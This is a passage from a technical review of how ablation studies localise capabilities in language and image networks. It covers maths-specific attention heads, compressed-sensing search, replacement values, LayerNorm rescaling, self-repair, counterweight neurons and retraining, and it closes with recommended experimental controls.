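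That qualification matters because the scores were much better for neurons than for residual dimensions. On one batch of Python code, the logarithms of the attribution scores and the true ablation scores correlated at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions. Choosing residual dimensions by attribution score was therefore little better than choosing them at random, which may explain part of the match between the two copies. Michaud and colleagues also tested the pruned models only on Python. The copy pruned by score might have lost more of its other abilities, which would be evidence of some specialisation.

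### Five heads out of 1,024

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found much sharper localisation. When they set the output of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points, from 78.5% to about 38%. Average accuracy fell by only 1.0 point on four general benchmarks, which cover everyday situations (HellaSwag), reading comprehension (BoolQ), science (ARC Challenge) and academic subjects (MMLU).

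Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K by about 6 points and the four general benchmarks by an average of 1.1 points. Removing the selected heads lowered GSM8K by almost seven times as much, but lowered the general benchmarks no more than removing random heads did. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with average values instead of zeros still lowered GSM8K by 36.3 points.

GSM8K requires a written solution, whereas the general benchmarks are multiple choice, so the selected heads might support long written answers of any kind and have little to do with maths. But removing them also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a set of short calculations that Bair and colleagues score as multiple choice. This makes a specific effect on maths much more plausible.

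Most of the damage came from two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16. Removing only these two lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied both heads in the same model and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. This is good corroboration, because Bair and colleagues found the heads from changes in accuracy alone. It also partly explains how the heads contribute. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that locating components does not explain this by itself.

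Bair and colleagues describe task-specific heads as "necessary, but not sufficient". In preliminary experiments, a model that kept these heads but lost most of the others performed poorly. "Necessary" is a little strong for the five maths heads, since Llama-3.1-8B still solves about half as many GSM8K problems without them as with them.

They also report that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. The GSM8K results don't support this when the drop is compared with what each model could do to begin with:

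| Model | Intact accuracy | Drop after removing five heads (points) | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% |

The smallest Llama lost the largest share of its accuracy, perhaps partly because five heads are 1% of its heads but only 0.5% of the largest Llama's. The effect on other tasks is better evidence that scale matters. Removing the heads chosen on GSM8K lowered accuracy on Arithmetic by only 2 points in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 60 in Llama-3.1-8B.

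### Finding heads by removing many at once

Testing every head in Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 evaluations of the model. A greedy search, which tests every head again after each removal, takes 5,120 to find five heads. Bair and colleagues found the maths heads with 100 evaluations by using *compressed sensing*, a signal-processing technique that reconstructs a signal from relatively few measurements when most of its values are zero or near zero.

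Suppose a model has eight heads, A to H, and scores 80 when intact. An experimenter removes several heads at once in each of three runs, restoring them between runs:

| Run | Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 50 |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | 80 |
| 3 | A, C, E, G | 50 |

The score fell by 30 in runs 1 and 3 but not in run 2. C is the only head removed in exactly those two runs, so the simplest explanation is that removing C lowers the score by 30 and removing any other head has no effect. Testing each head separately would have taken eight runs instead of three.

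There are other explanations, though. D and G might each cost 30 points, since D was removed only in run 1 and G only in run 3. Choosing C depends on the *sparsity assumption*, which is that only a few heads matter for the task. Bair and colleagues build this assumption in by using a lasso regression to estimate the effects. If xⱼ is the change in score from removing head *j*, and there are M runs, the regression minimises

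(1/2M) Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ Σ |xⱼ|

The predicted score for a run is the baseline plus xⱼ for each head j removed. Both explanations fit the three scores perfectly, but the absolute effects add up to 30 if C is responsible and 60 if D and G are, so the penalty favours C.

The predicted score also relies on an *additivity assumption*, that the damage from removing several heads is about the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Suppose that C and D can replace each other, so removing both lowers the score by 30 points and removing only one has no effect. The three scores are then 50, 80 and 80. D is the only head that was removed in run 1 but not in the other runs, so the regression attributes all 30 points to D, even though removing D alone would do no damage.

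In practice, the method is more likely to miss a pair of heads that back each other up than to attribute their effect to one of them. For GSM8K, each run removed about 20 heads (2%) from Llama-3.1-8B. The chance of removing both members of a particular pair is about 1 in 2,500 in a single run and only about 4% over 100 runs. Both heads will therefore usually get estimates near zero, as they would if tested one at a time.

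Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions between heads as well as their individual effects. Removing the five heads that ProxySPEX selected lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 points for their own method with 300 evaluations. This is weak evidence that interactions are unimportant, because they gave ProxySPEX only 500 evaluations, while its developers had used 5,000 in similar experiments. They also restricted it to three layers that included the two best-known maths heads.

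### How many heads are really on the list

If a capability depends on five particular heads, different search methods should find the same five. Bair and colleagues compared their method with tests that removed one head at a time. Of the five heads with the largest effects on maths in those tests, their method found a third with 100 evaluations and 53% with 300. They suggest that only two heads matter much and that the others in the top five have small effects, which makes them hard to rank.

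The lists they publish for Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. They used the greedy search, the one-at-a-time tests and two versions of compressed sensing. This table shows how many heads appear in the top five of all four methods, and the damage from removing the five heads chosen by the preferred version of compressed sensing. The last three rows come from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone do serious harm.

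| Capability | Heads on all four lists | Drop after removing five heads (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 2 | 48.4 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 1 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 1 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 1 | 34.5 |
| Hazardous biology | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 0 | 3.2 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 0 | 2.6 |

For each of the first four capabilities, one or two heads reliably matter, and the other heads on the list vary with the search. The swearing result needs some caution because it comes from only 12 prompts and measures the number of swear words in the answers. A model that refused more often would get a lower count even if it could still produce the same words.

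Removing attention heads did little damage to specialist knowledge with any of the methods. Such knowledge may be spread over many heads or stored mainly in the MLPs, which Bair and colleagues did not ablate.

### Heads that affect many tasks

Some heads matter for many tasks. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and found them mostly in the first two layers. Removing one such head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K from 78.5% to 1.2% and both programming benchmarks to zero. The model often repeated a single sentence when given a maths problem, and on one programming benchmark it consistently wrote a function to test whether a number is prime, whatever the question. "Universal" is an exaggeration, though, because the model's scores for swearing and rhyming hardly changed.

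The search sometimes returned universal heads, which Bair and colleagues removed from the lists of task-specific heads. This is reasonable, but it means the small losses on general benchmarks partly reflect how they selected the heads.

The WMDP results for smaller models show how a drop in one score can mislead. Removing a single head from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It also lowered MMLU, which covers subjects from law to mathematics, from 60.4% to 23.7%, while GSM8K fell by only 1.3 points and ARC Challenge did not fall. Someone who tested only hazardous biology would have missed the drop in MMLU and might have concluded that the head contained the model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

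Bair and colleagues suggest that this head supports knowledge questions in a particular multiple-choice format. MMLU and WMDP usually ask for the letter of the right answer, whereas ARC scoring usually compares the full text of each option. The model may therefore have kept its knowledge of biology and lost only the ability to match an answer to its letter. Asking the same questions without answer options would help test this.

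### Neurons for whole capabilities

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for capabilities in MLP neurons. They averaged a gradient-based score over many examples of a task and selected the neurons whose scores were furthest from the mean, typically 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. To check that the result was stable, they split each dataset in two and ran the search on each half. For GSM8K in Llama2-7B, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42%.

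They contrast this with individual facts, for which the best of three existing methods gave an average overlap of only 37.3% between five wordings of the same fact. They conclude that capabilities can be localised but individual facts cannot. The comparison isn't fair, because averaging over hundreds of examples removes much of the noise that affects a search based on one sentence. It also tends to favour neurons that matter for nearly every example. Still, in *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) also question whether a few neurons store each fact, arguing that this assumption may be too rigid.

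High overlap between the neurons found using two halves of a dataset shows that the search is repeatable, but not that the neurons are specific to a capability. Huang and colleagues' cross-task results suggest that they are not. Neurons for Emotion, which requires recognising the feeling in a short text, overlapped by 43% with those for film reviews, another test of sentiment, and by 40% with those for GSM8K.

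The deletions point the same way. This table gives the change in Llama2-7B's performance, in points, after Huang and colleagues set each group of neurons to zero:

| Neurons removed | Emotion | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located on GSM8K | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Located on Emotion | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Located on code | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

Removing either the maths neurons or the code neurons damaged emotion recognition slightly more than removing the emotion neurons did. Removing the code neurons also hurt emotion recognition twice as much as it hurt performance on code. Deleting the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on any task, so the selected neurons clearly matter, but much of their importance is general. The clearest sign of specialisation is that removing the maths or emotion neurons badly hurt performance on film reviews, while removing the code neurons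 hurt it very little.

The table has no column for maths because Llama2-7B scored 0.00% on GSM8K before any deletion and could not get worse. After one pass of training that changed only the selected neurons, it scored 24.52%. The model could probably already do some of the maths and needed to learn how to present its answers.

The same neurons can also be important for two capabilities in different ways. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a study of "safety neurons" in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behaviour. These neurons overlapped significantly with the neurons for helpfulness, but their activation patterns differed between the two behaviours. Deleting a shared neuron would affect both behaviours, whereas changing its activity might affect only one.

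### Testing explanations for the clash

Michaud and colleagues removed neurons and residual dimensions, and Bair and colleagues removed heads. Heads may be more specialised, but this can't be the whole explanation. Michaud and colleagues' copy pruned by score started out ahead, so the scores did identify neurons that were better to keep. Arora and colleagues also found that about 200 neurons controlled the choice of verb form in Llama 3.1 8B, so some narrow behaviours depend on few neurons.

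Recovery training is a more convincing explanation. It took thousands of training steps before Michaud and colleagues found no difference between scored and random pruning, whereas Bair and colleagues tested their model immediately after deleting the heads. A head can be essential to a trained model even if training could quickly replace it, as happened with the face filters in Miao and Dobs's image network.

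Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for this in language models. They set the neurons they had located in Llama2-7B to zero, trained all the other neurons for ten passes, and reached 25.06% on GSM8K. Training only the located neurons gave 25.75%. GPT-J reached 32.00% when trained without the located neurons, compared with 27.38% when only those neurons were trained. Training the located neurons is efficient, but the models could learn to do about as well without them.

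The two studies also used different measures. GSM8K accuracy can exaggerate small declines in ability because a solution has several steps and one mistake can spoil the answer. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time solves 78% of eight-step problems, but at 88.5% per step it solves only 38%. That is about the drop Bair and colleagues observed, but such a change might barely affect average loss over all the tokens in the solutions. This doesn't explain the even larger drop on Arithmetic, where the problems are short.

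The breadth of the capability probably matters too. Predicting Python files involves brackets, variable names, English comments, numbers and a lot of general knowledge. Even if each of these depended on only a few neurons, together they could involve much of the model. Adding two numbers is a much narrower task, so it is more likely to depend on a few heads.

Bair and colleagues also tested programming, using two Python benchmarks and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, the model that Michaud and colleagues pruned. Removing the five heads they selected for programming lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 25.3% on MBPP and from 31.1% to 29.1% on HumanEval. The 2.0-point drop on HumanEval is smaller than the 2.7 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost with five random heads removed. Neither study therefore found strong localisation for Python in a model of this size, even though Bair and colleagues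 removed heads, measured accuracy and did no retraining. The choice of task thus seems to explain a large part of the disagreement.

The most useful missing experiment would be to remove the maths heads from one copy of Llama-3.1-8B and five random heads from another, then train both briefly on maths. If the two copies recovered equally well after the same amount of training, the maths heads would be important to the original model but easy to replace, and both findings would hold in one model.

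### Removing heads to improve performance

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the compressed-sensing study, looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They tested each head separately on a discovery set and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every pair and trio of those ten, 165 more combinations, and tested the best choice on problems they had not used in the search.

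Removing at most three of the 576 attention heads in SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, raised its accuracy on Arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5%. The model solved 131 more of the 1,000 problems without any further training. Nguyen and colleagues tried three models on four tasks and found an improvement in all 12 cases. Some gains were small, such as SmolLM3's 1.6 points on MBPP. That is only eight problems out of 500 and could easily be chance, but the gain on Arithmetic is much too large for that.

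They offer a possible explanation using a small theoretical model with three attention heads and two tasks. U, V and W are each either 1 or −1. In task A, the model receives U and V and should answer V. In task B, it receives U and W and should answer 2U + W (their version allows other coefficients). The model has to give U the same weight in both tasks. Task A needs a weight of 0 and task B needs a weight of 2, so joint training produces a weight of 1, with a mean squared error of 1 on each task.

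Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each variable in one head, chosen at random. With probability 4/9, the head that carries U carries neither V nor W. Removing that head reduces the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. The trained model had the lowest possible combined error, so the head was a compromise between the two tasks rather than a failure of training.

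Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be what happens in SmolLM3. The gains they report are on the task they used to choose the heads, so we can't tell from them whether other abilities suffered. But the theory does illustrate a general problem with interpreting ablation scores. The head passes on U in both tasks, yet a researcher who tested only task A would call it harmful, while one who tested only task B would call it essential.

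A drop in performance can be equally ambiguous, since the deleted head may only have been offsetting an unhelpful signal from elsewhere. Evidence that the two main maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B attend to the numbers in a calculation makes it more likely that deleting them removes useful information. There is no such evidence for most heads on the published lists.

The sign of the score matters for pruning too. Ranking units by absolute value, as Michaud and colleagues did, makes sense for finding units with a large influence. It doesn't make sense for building the best small model, because it keeps units whose removal would improve the model.

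### Whether localisation shows where to edit

If a few units contain a piece of knowledge, those units should be a good place to change it. Many researchers have therefore checked their results by editing the units they had located and confirming that the model's behaviour changed. Peter Hase and colleagues examined the connection between locating knowledge and editing it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

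Causal tracing restores activations instead of removing them. The experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and adds random noise to the representation of "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer outputs "Paris". The experimenter then restores the original activations one place at a time. If restoring them in a particular layer brings back "Paris", that layer gets a high score for the fact.

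Hase and colleagues found that these scores did not predict which MLP layer was best to edit. An edit could work well in a layer with a low score. Huang and colleagues later similarly found that, in GPT-J, editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layer an earlier study had chosen.

An edit can change a model's answer without touching the place where the model stored the original fact, because every layer adds to the residual stream. The edited layer can add a signal for "Rome" strong enough to outweigh the signal for "Paris" from elsewhere. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but doesn't establish that the layer normally supplies it. Hase and colleagues accept editing as a reasonable check but argue that the experimenter also needs to try other locations, to find out whether the chosen one is necessary for the edit or the best place to make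 it.

Later work has supported both sides. Wang and Veitch found that well-optimised interventions on randomly chosen attention heads could change a model's behaviour very effectively, so success at a chosen head is weak evidence for localisation. In 2024, however, Guo and colleagues trained models to forget facts by changing only the components that seemed to retrieve them. The facts were then harder to recover than when the components were chosen by other methods, including causal tracing. Localisation may therefore be more useful for removing knowledge than for overwriting it, if researchers have some understanding of what the located components do.

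## Tests of ablation itself: replacement values, compensation and retraining

When Bair and colleagues removed the five maths heads from Llama-3.1-8B, replacing them with zeros did 4.3 points more damage than replacing them with average values. The heads were the same, so the difference comes from the method of removal. It is modest here, but the replacement value can matter much more, and can even make removing a useful unit look like an improvement.

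### Three replacement values for one unit

Suppose a unit has the value 6 on every true statement and 4 on every false one, and its average is 5. The next layer subtracts 5, and a positive result counts as evidence that the statement is true. *Zero ablation* sets the unit to 0, *mean ablation* sets it to its average, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another randomly chosen input.

| Treatment of the unit | Signal on a true statement | Signal on a false statement |
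|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 | −1 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | −5 | −5 |
| Resample ablation | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

Mean ablation removes the information without adding a misleading signal. Zero ablation makes the unit signal "false" for every statement, five times as strongly as any signal it normally sends. The network would then do badly on true statements and might improve on false ones, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network uses the unit only for true statements.

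Zero is sometimes a unit's usual value. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on nine inputs in ten and 50 on the tenth averages 5, so mean ablation sets it to a value it never has. The experimenter therefore needs to look at the full distribution of a unit's activations before choosing a replacement.

Resample ablation always uses a value that occurs naturally, though it may not fit the other units' values on the current input. It is also noisy, since half the draws in this example change nothing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and still found substantial variation between draws.

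Deleting a unit has the same effect on the next layer as zero ablation. If the unit's mean activation is 5, deleting it and adding 5 times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases has the same effect as mean ablation. Resample ablation has no such equivalent, because the replacement value changes from run to run.

Setting a filter's weights to zero can still leave its channel with a nonzero value if batch normalisation follows the filter. Suppose the batch normalisation has a stored average of 5, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 1 and a shift of 3. If the filter outputs only zeros, batch normalisation turns them into (0 − 5)/2 + 3 = 0.5 at every position. Deleting the channel along with its scale and shift avoids this.

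### How normalisation spreads a removal

At test time, batch normalisation normally uses averages stored during training, so removing one channel does not rescale the others. Transformers usually use *LayerNorm* or a similar method, which calculates a new divisor for every token from the whole residual stream. If the stream contained only 3 and 4, dividing by its length of 5 would give 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the 3 reduces the length to 4, so the remaining number becomes 1.0 instead of 0.8.

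Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what this does to the logit of a possible next token. If a head in the last layer is ablated and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Here S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. The head's *direct effect* is the amount its output adds to the logit without passing through later components. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If the divisor falls so that S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, not −0.50. If the ratio is 1.06, removing the head raises the logit by 0.07, so the head appears to lower the logit even though its direct effect is positive.

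Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Across several models, they estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough indication. They recommend either holding the divisor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

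### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Other parts of the network can also compensate for a removal. Kevin Wang and colleagues documented an early case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. Three *name-mover heads* help the model answer "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight *backup* heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

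McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a Chinchilla model with seven billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the predicted answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

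Dropout cannot be the only cause, because Google DeepMind trained this model without it. It had been suggested as a cause because it might train a network to work with parts missing.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy example to show two ways a later component can reduce an earlier component's ablation score to zero. In both networks, the early component adds 1 to the output. In the first, a later component subtracts whatever the early one added, so the output is 0 with or without the early component. In the second, the later component adds 1 only when the early one is missing, so the output is always 1. The early component's ablation score is zero in both networks, although only the second has a backup for it.

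Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

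Part of the repair came from neurons that normally opposed the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In one test on Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different prompts often involved different neurons, and Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation for self-repair was unlikely.

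### Opposition in the intact network

Two studies from 2026 suggest that much of this compensation reflects something the network does even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and reducing it made the next layer oppose it less, in a nearly linear relationship.

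Along some directions, the next layer cancelled almost everything the previous layer had added, but along others it added more of the same. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, which does have backup heads, so such opposition can't explain every case of self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the idea on much smaller parts. They asked four language models to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute. In each model, they identified one or two *core* neurons that strongly supported the right verdict. They then changed the core's activity by a measured amount and observed how later parts of the model responded.

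They express each change as a *dose*, λ. If the core neuron's normal value on a statement is *a*, the midpoint between its values on the two paired statements is *m*, and the experimenter sets it to *v*, then

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

The intact network is at λ = 1. At λ = 0, the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. In the example of the unit with values 6 and 4, mean ablation gives a dose of λ = 0. Zero ablation gives −5 on true statements, which reverses and magnifies the signal, and +5 on false ones, which magnifies the correct signal.

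Even mean ablation can give a large dose when the two values in a pair are close together. If the unit had the values 5.9 and 5.5 on one pair, setting it to the overall average of 5 would give a dose of −3.5 on the true statement. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction with mean ablation. Two studies described as removing a neuron can therefore test very different interventions.

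To measure a later unit's contribution, E, they replaced its activity with its activity on the partner statement and recorded how far the lead of the right verdict fell. They repeated this with the core at different doses. The results fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term *own* is the unit's contribution when the core has no signal, and γ is how strongly the unit's contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with negative γ a *counterweight* and one with positive γ a *relay*.

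One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B, a neuron in layer 38, contributed about −2.1 logits in the intact model, summed over the two statements in a pair, so it pushed against the right verdict. With the core fully reversed, it contributed about +1.1. A straight line between these points passes through −0.5 at a dose of 0, where the core's signal is removed. The neuron would therefore appear to contribute 1.6 logits of repair, when it would still be pushing against the right verdict, only less strongly than before the ablation.

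Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, mostly single neurons but also some directions within attention heads and MLPs. γ differed reliably from zero in 68 units, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of the unit's response range. The responses generally did not stay flat and then rise, as they would if a unit switched on only after the core's signal had fallen below some level.

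The weights also partly predicted the strength of the response. The more closely a later unit's incoming weights matched the core's output direction, the larger γ tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

This is good evidence for standing opposition in one task, but it doesn't show that genuine backups are rare. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth or falsity, so 68 out of 81 is not an estimate for the whole network. They tested only the token that gives the verdict, and a straight line usually stops fitting the results beyond a dose of −1. They acknowledge that a unit could be inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

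A unit that contributes nothing in the intact model can also produce a straight line. If *own* is 2 and γ is −2, the unit contributes 0 at a dose of 1 and 2 at a dose of 0, so in an ordinary ablation experiment it would look exactly like a dormant backup. The unit would always be sensitive to the core, but "opposition" would misleadingly describe what it does in the intact model.

The results don't rule out the LayerNorm effect either. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues mostly reversed the core's signal instead of deleting it, and they point out that reversing a signal doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, as deleting it does.

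### A verdict that depends on one or two neurons

The same study contains one of the strongest cases of localisation to single neurons in a language model. The table shows how many logits the right verdict leads by, summed over the true and false statements in a pair. Reversing a core means giving it the value it has on the opposite statement.

| Model | Core neurons | Lead, intact | Lead, core reversed | Fall |
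|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries about half of the total effect. This overstates its share, because reversing a signal does more than remove it. Reversing every activation in the Llama model would move the lead from 7.78 to −7.78, a fall of 200%, so the single neuron accounts for about a quarter of the largest change that swapping the two statements could produce. If the response is roughly linear, removing the neuron's signal without reversing it would lower the lead by about 26%.

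This is still remarkable for one of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. But the models still favoured the right verdict on average with their cores reversed, so the cores are not strictly necessary. Ahmad and colleagues studied only this task, so it is unclear whether the same neurons matter for other judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a review is positive.

### Finding backups after removing a circuit

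Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, finds units that become important after a known circuit is removed. The experimenter supplies a *primary set*, such as the three name-mover heads. The method measures the effect of removing each remaining head, once with the primary set in place and once without it, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows when the primary set is absent.

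In the wheel network, the method would identify B2 as a backup because removing it matters only after B1 has been removed. A filter that has no effect in either condition scores zero. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name-movers, so the method needs 284 evaluations, whereas testing every pair of those heads would take 9,870.

Gong and colleagues checked whether conditional co-ablation could find the eight backup heads already known from earlier work. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head. This was 94.1% for conditional co-ablation and 66.5% for the best standard score computed on the intact model. The figure for conditional co-ablation rose to 98.3% when they held the LayerNorm divisors fixed, so rescaling did not create the result.

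Gong and colleagues strengthened this result with a demanding control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the name-movers, changed the output by a similar amount and were at similar depths. When the 16 best matches replaced the name-movers as the primary set, the success rate fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name-movers in particular, not to damage in general.

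They also removed the name-movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that those eight could not compensate. This lowered the correct name's lead by a further 0.90 logits. Holding random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, though that result varied widely. The selected heads therefore contribute to the compensation.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads whose effects grew more also tended to contribute more to repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the experimenter to know a primary set already. It would probably miss a counterweight like the one in Gemma, because removing the core's signal shrinks that neuron's effect from −2.1 to about −0.5, even though this change helps the right verdict.

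### When joint removals do less than expected

Ablating the backup heads together with the name-movers did more damage than their separate effects would predict. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov set latents of a sparse autoencoder to zero, singly and in groups, and measured the damage as the change in latents at a later layer.

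In an earlier study of 20 pairs of latents, the effect of removing both was typically 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For groups of three, the ratio was about 0.59, so if removing each latent alone had an effect of 1, removing all three would have an effect of about 1.8 instead of 3. Across eight groups of three and 5,000 measured effects on later latents, only seven joint effects were larger than the sum of the separate effects.

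Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more latents are removed. The latents may well carry overlapping information, but they do not behave like backups. Removing a backup does more damage once the main unit has been removed, whereas removing a third latent here usually did very little once the other two had been removed. The wheel detector that needed all three of its units showed the same negative interaction.

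Another possible cause of a ratio below one is that a latent's strength can't fall below zero. Suppose a later latent has a strength of 1 and removing either of two earlier latents alone lowers it by 0.6. Removing both can lower it only to zero, so the joint effect is 1, while the separate effects add up to 1.2, giving a ratio of 0.83. A ratio below one is therefore not enough to show that two units do the same job.

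Kendiukhov also tested 4,065 latents in one layer, not just those with a known biological meaning. Of the 20 with the most effects on later layers, eight had no biological label. Studies that choose units because they are easy to interpret, as Ahmad and colleagues did by selecting on words for truth and falsity, may therefore miss influential units.

### What recovery after retraining shows

Self-repair happens within a single run of the network, without changing any weights. Recovery training changes the weights, so it measures how much further learning a damaged network needs to regain a capability. If the network could have learned the capability just as quickly without any of the old mechanism, fast recovery is not evidence that part of that mechanism survived.

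Michaud and colleagues' parity networks come close to meeting this condition because composite parities are so hard to learn from scratch, but the researchers measured that difficulty on a slightly different version of the task.

Most capabilities lack such a clear baseline. Suppose a language model loses its ability to do arithmetic and regains it after 200 training steps, while an untrained model of the same size needs 20,000. Something useful must have survived, but it might be only general knowledge of text and numerals. A better comparison is a model trained on similar text without arithmetic. If that model also learns arithmetic in about 200 steps, the damaged model may simply have relearned it. If it takes 5,000, the damaged model probably kept part of its mechanism for arithmetic.

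Another test is to retrain the network on part of a capability and measure the rest. Miao and Dobs's network recovered its ability to recognise faces after losing its face filters, but they retrained it on the face task itself. An experimenter could instead retrain it on photographs of half the people, keeping the output weights for the other half fixed, and then test it on that other half. Since the retraining would include no photographs of the second half, better recognition of them would suggest that the information had survived.

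Some quick recoveries only correct a side effect of the ablation. Zero-ablating a unit whose average activation is 5 removes a constant input to the next layer as well as the unit's information. Retraining can restore the constant by adjusting a few biases, which turns zero ablation into mean ablation without rebuilding any mechanism. In a network with batch normalisation, retraining also updates the stored averages, which can have a similar effect. Measuring recovery from a mean-ablated network avoids most of this problem.

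Slow recovery can be misleading too. Sager and colleagues found that removing almost unused neurons nearly doubled the time a network took to learn a new task. A heavily pruned network may therefore recover slowly because it has few spare units, even if much of the old mechanism remains. Comparing it with a network that has lost the same number of randomly chosen units helps to show whether the slow recovery is due to the loss of spare units or the loss of the mechanism.

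### Controls for a unit-removal study

A study that uses unit removal to localise a capability should include these controls:

- Plot the activations of the selected units, and repeat the main result with at least two replacement values. If zero ablation and mean ablation disagree, check which value the units normally have.
- In a transformer, run the ablation both normally and with the normalisation divisors fixed at their original values.
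- Remove random groups of the same size from the same layers. Where possible, also remove other groups that do as much overall damage.
- Select the units on one set of examples and measure the damage on another.
- Test other capabilities, including some that use the same answer format, and report each result separately as well as the average. Measure loss or logits alongside accuracy, which can hide small changes.
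- Remove the selected units singly and together, then test the remaining units again to look for backups.
- Keep only the selected units and ablate the rest if the claim is that they are sufficient.
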